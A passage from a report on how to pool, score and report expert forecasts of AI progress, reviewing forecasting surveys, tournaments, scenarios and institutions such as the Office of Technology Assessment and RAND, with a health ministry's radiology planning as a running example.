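| Neighbouring subject | How many hospitals will have bought the software by the next official count? | How many hospitals in another country were using electronic records in 2015, according to an internal survey? (last resort) |

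The Forecasting Research Institute already did something similar in LEAP's eighth wave, when it asked for near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon as well as AGI dates.

The calibration score assumes that the true answers are independent, but AI results tend to surprise everybody in the same direction. If AI advances unusually fast in 2027, the answers to fifteen questions about that year may all be above most experts' medians. The formula will then count one surprise as fifteen and give most of the weight to the habitual optimists. Organisers can reduce this problem by spreading the questions over several years and including some on which an optimist would probably do badly, such as how soon hospitals will replace their old computers.

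The bigger difficulty is that skill on test questions may not carry over to long-range forecasts. Hanea and Nane want test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A forecast for 2045 depends heavily on that second kind of judgement, such as how much a fall in investment would slow research. Test questions can't ask for dates twenty years ahead, because the answers must be known soon enough to score the experts.

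Weighting forecasters by past accuracy might not change the combined forecast much. Murphy and colleagues compared how accurate members of the public had been in earlier studies with what they forecast in LEAP, and found only weak correlations, between −0.2 and 0.27. The more accurate people tended to expect slower progress in drug discovery and self-driving taxis but more investment in AI. If experts are similar, a sponsor would get nearly the same forecasts with or without the weights.

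A ministry with a panel of thirty experts could reasonably use performance weights for forecasts one to three years ahead, where the test questions resemble the real ones. For 2040 and beyond, it should lead with the equally weighted forecast and use the performance-weighted one as a check. If the two forecasts differ by ten years, the ministry should find out which experts caused the difference and read their reasons.

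### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

A pooled forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts disagree. Statisticians separate the two with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central dates

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in years. Consider three panels of two experts each:

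| Central dates | Each expert's own standard deviation | Share from own uncertainty | Share from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 and 2040 | 10 years | 100% | 0% |
| 2033 and 2047 | 7 years | 50% | 50% |
| 2030 and 2050 | almost none | about 0% | about 100% |

All three panels have a pooled mean of 2040 and a total standard deviation of about ten years, but a ministry should respond to them differently. Both experts in the first panel agree that nobody can know much yet, so the ministry needs a plan it can change later. At least one expert in the third panel is badly wrong, and it would be worth paying to find out why the two disagree, perhaps by having them exchange reasons as in a Delphi study. The pooled date of 2040 is particularly misleading for the third panel, because neither expert expects anything to happen then.

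LEAP's experts are most like the second panel. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. The split varies by question. For the share of work hours that AI will assist, uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 53% for 2030. Members of the public differed more from one another, and their own uncertainty made up 37% of the total.

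These shares are approximate, because variance depends heavily on the tails, which the analysts had to fill in. They also come from forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, so the split could be quite different for AGI dates.

Analysts can also ask why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over AI's economic effects came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI will progress.

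Adamczewski's merged forecast from the AI Impacts survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of respondents' answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Part of that disagreement comes from the different wordings of the question.

### Errors that experts share

Averaging cancels people's errors only if the errors differ. Let *r* be the correlation between any two respondents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If everyone's errors are about the same size, the average of *n* correlated respondents is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

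*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

| Correlation | 30 respondents | 300 respondents | 3,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 75 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is only 0.1, the average of 300 answers is less accurate than the average of ten independent ones. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 years, the average of the 300 correlated answers would typically miss by nearly five years, compared with about one year if the answers were independent.

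Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors in forecasting AI dates are correlated, because measuring that would take many long-range forecasts whose outcomes are known. Cooke and colleagues cite research on older panels in other fields in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors. AI researchers' errors are probably more correlated, because they read the same papers, follow the same test results and often trained in the same few departments. They also answer the same questionnaire, and the 17-year gap between the answers to its two versions shows how far wording alone can shift a whole group's forecasts.

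Experts seem to have shared some of their past errors. In 2023, their pooled forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. AI solved one in three years. A single early result is compatible with a sensible forecast, but if the roughly 250 respondents had made independent errors, their combined date would probably have been closer to the actual one.

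The margin of error usually reported with a survey result shows how much the average would change if the organisers drew another sample of similar people. It doesn't include mistakes that respondents share, because the new sample would probably make them too. In a survey of well over a thousand researchers this margin is narrow, and readers can easily mistake it for the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive.

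If the average correlation is 0.1, adding 270 similar people to the ministry's panel of thirty would be equivalent to adding only two independent experts. Replacing some of the thirty with people who rely on different evidence would do more. If that halved the correlation to 0.05, the panel would be worth about twelve independent experts instead of eight, at no extra cost.

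## Scoring expert forecasts against what happened

Pooling a panel's answers gives a sponsor a single forecast but doesn't show whether it is accurate. Checking that requires questions whose deadlines have passed and a rule for scoring the answers. Enough AI questions have resolved since 2022 to begin scoring forecasts, though the dates that matter most to a health ministry are still years away.

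### The Brier score and one gold medal

The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had forecast this three years earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary of its September 2025 accuracy report, puts the superforecasters' probability for this outcome at 2.3% and the experts' at 8.6%. Their scores are:

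- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both scores are poor, and the experts' is slightly better. If the AI systems had fallen a few points short of gold, the superforecasters would have had the better score, 0.0005 against the experts' 0.007.

One event proves little. If perfectly calibrated experts give each of many events an 8.6% chance, about one in twelve will occur. The experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. That is a reason to favour the experts on similar questions, but a few results on other questions could offset this evidence.

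The formula also shows why it takes so many questions to rank forecasters. If an event's real chance is *p* and someone states *q*, their average score will be

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Nobody can avoid the first part, which comes from chance. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by saying what they believe. But the penalty can be small. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and one person says 50% while another says 60%. The second person scores 0.11 worse if the event doesn't happen and 0.09 better if it does, an average loss of 0.01. It would take about 400 independent questions like this to distinguish the difference clearly from luck.

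### Thirty-eight questions from 2022

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests, and both groups had given the actual outcomes less than a 50% chance. The Brier scores here treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Experts' score | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
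| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 0.58 | 9.7% | 0.82 |

Both groups would have scored better by answering "50%" each time. The experts did better than the other group on all four, but the same rapid improvement in language models drove every result, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

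The experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

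AI and climate experts both expected more from their own field's technology than superforecasters did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters, and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may have seen something that superforecasters missed, or they may just have had specialists' usual optimism about their subject, in a field that happened to speed up. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

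The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public but failed to beat either algorithm. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Still, a sponsor should always score a panel against a trend line, since drawing one takes almost no work.

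### The older record

Trend lines had also done well in earlier technology forecasting. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

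Expert forecasts had the most events that came true, but quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. A health ministry needs to know when. The experts' success at predicting whether something will happen may also be partly due to the events they chose, because it is easier to be right about a modest improvement than a breakthrough.

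The forecasts in that study were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the reason is not clear from the data.

Armstrong and Sotala looked at predictions of human-level AI, most of which nobody could score yet. They reported that the predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the predictions were made. They also reported that experts did no better than anyone else, but that finding rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace's corrected figures suggest that the cluster came largely from people working directly on general intelligence.

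The clustering doesn't measure accuracy, although people often cite it as proof that AI dates are worthless. A forecast of "twenty years" was wrong in 1965 but may turn out to be right for those who made it in 2012. Published predictions could also cluster within a working lifetime even if opinions didn't, because someone who expects human-level AI in two centuries has little reason to publish a date.

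Later forecasts named specific tasks, which made them easier to check. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace of progress "just right". By then AI could write high school essays but still couldn't fold laundry or win at Angry Birds. An overall verdict like this can hide individual forecasts that were much too early or much too late.

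Open Philanthropy analyzed AI forecasts on the platform Metaculus, including some from a tournament with cash prizes. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Nobody outside the organization had thoroughly checked the analysis, but later results have partly matched its findings.

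### What the standing panel got wrong

LEAP now has a short track record. Its early results appear in Murphy and colleagues and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd, a panel member, compared several of its forecasts with events in October 2026. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, provides one of the outcomes.

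| Question | Forecasters and date | Median forecast | Outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts, summer 2025 | 31% | 40.7% | Murphy and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | Experts, summer 2025 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues; Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts, November to December 2025 | 14% | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
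| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts, April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The 2025 forecast was better than it looks in the table once the experts' ranges are considered. The typical expert put a 75% chance on a score of 41.3% or less, and the result was just within that limit. The longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed 93% more than four years before then.

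Todd gives the end-of-2025 score as 40%, which is the same result rounded. But Todd's forecast of 32% "by the end of 2026" is harder to reconcile with the panel's records, because Murphy and colleagues asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030. The 32% was probably for the end of 2025, which would make the error modest rather than very large.

Other published FrontierMath figures measure different things. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, and that 57% had been solved by some model in at least one run. The panel was asked for the highest score of one model, so 29% was the relevant figure. Scoring the forecasts against the 57% figure would have made every forecaster look far too cautious.

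The sources also give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% soon after the survey closed, while Todd says that AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. The hard set for that quarter had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's article, so 33% is five problems solved and 53% would be eight. The two figures may come from different models or different sets of problems. The median forecast of 14% was too low in either case, but with so few problems, each one solved adds nearly seven percentage points. The reader also noted that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one.

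METR's result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours 6 minutes, 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. More than seven months were left, so the result doesn't yet show that the forecast was wrong. Todd dates the result to April instead of May, perhaps because the model appeared then. Todd had forecast six hours and in October still thought that was on track.

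### The 2025 survey and its better results

Forecasters didn't always expect too little. At around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast the coming year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom came through posts on X and a newsletter. Of the 73% who had some experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Their results on benchmarks were good:

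| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
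| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

(The OSWorld figure was 66.3% when Epoch AI first published its review, and it later corrected the number. With the first figure the forecast looks nearly right, and with the second it is clearly low.)

Respondents also gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for the risk from models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50%" each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category. This can happen whenever the subject of a forecast also controls the measurement.

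Fifteen people on Metaculus were much too optimistic about the same FrontierMath result. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median forecast of 65.7% and a lower quartile of 52%, both well above the actual 40.7%. The AI Digest respondents forecast 40%. LEAP's experts forecast 31%, a larger error, although they answered last, when only a few months of the year remained.

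### Stale starting figures

The two groups' forecasts may differ partly because they started from different scores. AI Digest's respondents could see a FrontierMath score of 24% once OpenAI had announced its o3 model, and their median forecast was 40%. LEAP's organisers used Epoch AI's own tests, in which the best score was 19%, and their experts' median forecast was 31%. Both medians are about two-thirds higher than the starting score, so the two groups may have expected a similar pace of progress.

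The revenue question had a similar fault. AI Digest gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure explains some of the error, but revenue grew nearly fivefold, which hardly anyone expected.

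Forecasters seem to have underestimated the share of work that AI would assist by the end of 2025 but overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd says most forecasters expected 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%. LEAP's panellists had worked from an outdated starting level of 2% instead of 4.1%. If these figures are comparable, forecasters expected the share to double, and it grew by only about 40%.

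A sponsor should publish the starting figure with each forecast, and score the growth the experts expected as well as the level they predicted. If a panel works from an out-of-date count of the hospitals that use AI on scans, its forecast could be too low, and look pessimistic, even though the panel overestimated growth.

### Open problems in mathematics

The largest known forecasting errors are in mathematics. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem was about 2054. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked LEAP's panel about the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040.

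On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with the company's Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow.

These events came about 28 years before the researchers' median date. A median of 2054 probably leaves only a small chance of such an early result. If respondents thought the problem equally likely to be solved in any year, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4.5% chance by the end of 2026, which gives a Brier score of 0.91.

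LEAP's experts did better, though it's too early to say how much better. For 2030, their median was 20.4% and the superforecasters' was 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from late 2026 therefore can't qualify before late 2028.

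This will produce some odd scores. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, read the rules and gave only a 2% chance by 2027. His forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0004, which is nearly perfect, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The 2030 question could also resolve as "no", because the Clay institute took seven years to accept the only earlier solution, and a similar delay would last until 2033. A forecaster who gave 20% for 2030 would score 0.04 in that case, but 0.64 if the institute accepts a proof in time.

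Both scores would be correct, but they measure different things. Mayland's 2% was a good forecast of what the institute would do by 2027, but it gives little information about what AI would do. A sponsor who wants to learn about AI capabilities should score the date of the proof separately.

An even stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Seventeen forecasters gave a median of December 2035. The Riemann proof might not count because Alpöge had a part in it.

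Hardly anyone expected AI to solve a Millennium problem so soon. Todd expected a larger gap between problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and genuinely new ideas, and so gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Mayland gave 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median, largely because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. That implied a solution in mid-2026, and a rival company solved one about two months after that.

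The large misses in mathematics overlap because Olympiad gold, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems all depend on the same ability. Someone who underestimated it would have been wrong on all three. One of LEAP's more optimistic experts had explained that mathematics suits current AI because it is easy to put into text and a computer can usually check the answer, so developers can reward a model for getting it right. Hospital scans offer fewer such checks, since it may take years to find out whether a shadow was cancer. The results in mathematics are therefore a good reason to distrust late dates for other work that computers can check, but a weaker reason to move a date for radiology.

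### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some prominent forecasts were too early. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% as of July 2026. An advance that the scenario expected to take 12 months would have taken about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

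Results for individual measures varied widely:

- **Software repair.** The scenario had SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- **OpenAI's annualised revenue.** The forecast was $18 billion and the outcome about $20 billion.
- **OpenAI's valuation.** Leading companies were to reach $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI did so in October.
- **METR's time horizon.** Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times that of the curve the project had originally published, which contained an error.

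Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own project's predictions, but they don't seem to have been generous. They averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66% of the expected pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Todd's figure of 70% to 90% comes from a later update by the same project, so part of the difference is due to AI progress speeding up in 2026.

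Leaders of AI companies also often predicted advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025, Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce. The fourth miss was the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. A ministry that cut training places because of that forecast would now have too few radiologists for its hospitals.

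The ledger's score of one in five is an unfair measure of these people's judgement, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and gives no credit for being nearly right. Its verdicts are also debatable. Neither Altman's forecast about agents nor *AI 2027*'s claim that AI would work more like an employee in 2025 had a written rule for what would count as correct. The site marks Altman's forecast as missed, while Lifland and Kokotajlo judge the *AI 2027* claim "fairly accurate".

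Todd judges company leaders less harshly. In his comparison, they were only a little too optimistic about the last 18 months of progress, while the experts, the superforecasters and the public all underestimated it. Todd suggests that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18 months. Sponsors can use this to correct a company's short-term promises, but Todd fitted the rule after the event to a period of unusually fast progress. It wouldn't have helped with Hinton's forecast, and there is no reason to think that a promise about 2040 will be late by the same proportion.

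Effects outside the AI companies have been slower to appear. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by 2026, and they were right. AI Digest's respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there was, perhaps because people who follow AI closely overestimate how much others think about it. Revenue is the exception, and exceeded even the forecast in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

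Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. A health ministry's panel, for example, may forecast the test scores of scan-reading software quite well and still be wrong about how many hospitals will rely on it.

### Do good short-range scores support a long-range date?

Half of AI Digest's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that the respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030.

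The survey's other results undercut that inference, because people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but Epoch AI found that the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the scores don't favor either forecast.

One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, disagree about how closely test scores track progress towards HLMI. Erdil could predict every score correctly and still expect HLMI to take decades.

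In this survey, though, the early group forecast higher benchmark scores than the later group. The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, so the early group may have been somewhat too high and the later group too low by a similar amount. A year may have been too short to show which group was more accurate.

The survey also had few respondents who gave very late dates. Since 90% expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "later" group gave dates in the 2030s. A sponsor can't use their scores to judge whether someone who says 2035 is more reliable than someone who says 2070. The two write-ups also describe the milestone differently. Epoch AI quotes a definition that covers every task, apparently including physical ones, while the AI Futures Project describes it as covering only cognitive tasks.

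The 2022 tournament had a much wider range of opinion, but the result was similar. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with any of their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Choosing the most accurate participants would therefore not have changed the group's forecast of those risks much. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless for long-range questions, since many of the 38 had nothing to do with AI and nobody knows which estimates for 2100 are right.

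More tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This question will be a better test than a one-year benchmark forecast, but it is still a single event and depends on one person's opinion.

A ministry doesn't have to wait that long to learn from a panel's mistakes, because the reasons for forecasting a late date can be proved wrong before that date arrives. In 2025, some LEAP panellists thought that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over, and one mathematician doubted that language models could ever excel at complex mathematics. Murphy and colleagues published those explanations, and by late 2026 events had refuted both. If a radiologist on the ministry's panel said 2045 because language models can't reason, the ministry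 should ask for a new forecast. But progress in mathematics doesn't answer the objection that rare diseases provide too few images to test on.

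## Reporting a forecast so that sponsors and users can trust and use it

Officials can't check a forecast for 2034 until then, so they mostly have to judge it by how the organisers worked and how they wrote up the result. Trust doesn't guarantee a sponsor's continued support, however. The US Congress closed one of its own offices even though both parties trusted that office's reports on technology.

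### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that the main motive was to get technical advice from outside the executive branch. One senator had complained that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had designed a programme and would spend its money.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes rules that gave neither party control of the office. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, and the chair alternated between the two houses. The board appointed the director and could dismiss them. A committee chair or the board could request a study, as could the director after consulting the board.

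The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported that studies began only at the request of members of both parties. But under the U.S. Code (2005), a committee chair could request a study alone, while the committee's senior minority member had to go through the chair.

Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked with outside advisers and reviewers, and described the likely effects of several policies instead of recommending one. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 study by two think tanks, which found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible, largely because it avoided firm stands on policy. Either party could cite its reports in a debate because both had helped to oversee them.

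In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control but accused the office of slanting a study of President Reagan's missile defence plan. OTA's director had asked three analysts to review the disputed study, and they backed it, but Heritage said all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. A member of Congress later defended the study, saying that OTA had simply reported that the technology wouldn't work as claimed. He may have been right, but including a reviewer who favoured the plan would have made the study harder to dismiss.

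Republicans took control of the House in 1995 for the first time in 40 years, after promising to cut government. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, describe the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as largely symbolic. Republican leaders wanted to eliminate one of Congress's own agencies to gain the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA cost about $22 million a year, less than 1% of Congress's budget, and worked mainly for committees, so few members stood to lose much. Resentment over the missile defence study and suspicion of bias played a smaller part. At a hearing that April, the Heritage Foundation's witness called OTA's work good and useful but argued against keeping the agency.

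Critics also complained that other agencies did the same work and that OTA was slow. Its full assessments took 18 months on average, and a former chair of the House science committee said that they too often arrived after Congress had decided.

Both parties trusted OTA's reports because its procedure was good, but they didn't need the office, since no step in passing a law depended on its reports. A health ministry could copy OTA's balanced board and avoid this weakness. Its panel could report a month before the ministry sets each year's training places, and the ministry could require the decision paper to state how it used the forecast. The panel couldn't take 18 months over a report, as OTA did, because AI would change too much in that time.

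### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used similar safeguards in the second *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that governments began after a summit in 2023. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Like OTA, they recommended no policies.

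A median of the writers' dates would have hidden their disagreement about how AI will develop. One of them, Tom Davidson, has built a model in which AI that helps with AI research could compress decades of progress into a few years. Another, Sayash Kapoor, argues that technologies of this kind have historically taken decades to transform an economy.

In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three plausible paths to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps for lack of data or energy. It could continue at its recent pace, or it could accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. This helps readers because each path comes with a cause they can watch for.

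But the summary doesn't give the odds of each path, and almost anything that happens by 2030 will fit one of the three. This makes it hard to attack and hard to score. A minister who has to fund either 300 or 400 training places needs to know which path is most likely.

### What RAND found and recommended

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* is a guide for people who have to act on forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its main criticism of the field is that nobody can check these forecasts properly, because none has resolved yet. Small teams build the most influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. RAND recommends funding independent teams to run these checks, as climate scientists do with their models.

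The researchers disclosed that language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had written most of the text, under human direction. They also listed the mistakes they had found in the drafts, including citations of papers that didn't exist, misattributed quotations, outdated facts and overstated confidence. Each co-author then checked every reference independently.

Some errors survived in the published text. It repeats the claim that experts' predictions of AI were indistinguishable from other people's, which Grace had corrected ten years earlier. It also describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, although the survey's organisers had told respondents to ignore adoption. A reader could mistake 2116 for a forecast of when employers will have replaced all workers. Outsiders can't tell whether a person or a model introduced these errors, and people had been repeating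 the first one for years. The disclosure is still good practice, because readers then know which kinds of mistake to look for.

RAND also advises forecasters to link their questions to choices. If a ministry learns only that an event has a 20% chance, it can't tell whether anything it does would change that. It could ask for the chance that AI will be able to report most scans by 2035 if the ministry pays for a shared library of rare-disease images, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference would help it decide whether to buy the library. (The panellists must treat the purchase as the ministry's own choice, not as a sign that the technology is already going well.)

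Another recommendation is to agree in advance on which events should trigger a reassessment. RAND's examples include AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait.

Later in the same report, the researchers warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It is also hard to know in advance which thresholds will matter. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a review rather than a decision. For example, if scan-reading software passes a large trial, the ministry could reconvene its panel within six weeks without having promised to cut any posts.

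RAND suggests that workforce policy can mostly respond to effects that governments observe, such as lost jobs, but that governments need to build support for displaced workers in advance. Planning for radiology needs to start even earlier, because a ministry that waits until hospitals have too many radiologists will already have another twelve years' worth in training.

### Should planners use dates at all?

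RAND's most debatable advice is to treat forecasts as tools for building scenarios, "not point estimates to optimize around". RAND wants governments to prepare for AI futures that are plausible, serious and not yet covered by any plan, just as military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This works well for emergency plans, which cost little compared with the disaster. It works less well when preparing for one future makes another worse. Suppose a ministry is considering cutting 100 training places. If hospitals no longer need those radiologists by 2039, the cut saves £60 million. If hospitals do need them, the shortage costs £120 million. Let *p* be the chance that hospitals won't need them. The cut pays on average only if

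*p* × 60 > (1 − *p*) × 120

so *p* has to be more than two-thirds. At 40% the ministry should keep the places, and at 80% it should cut them. Both futures are plausible in either case, so a pair of scenarios can't settle the matter.

Scenarios are also difficult to score, so it is hard to learn whose judgement to trust next time. Without probabilities, there is no obvious limit to what a government should spend on preparing for a disaster, and RAND itself acknowledges that the argument for playing safe can justify almost any amount.

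RAND is right that a single date is a poor basis for a plan, but a probability for each year avoids that problem and still lets the ministry do the calculation. Scenarios are more useful for finding options that work in several futures. For example, the ministry might train doctors more broadly so that they can move to another specialty. But if the broader training costs more, the ministry needs the probabilities to judge whether it is worth the money.

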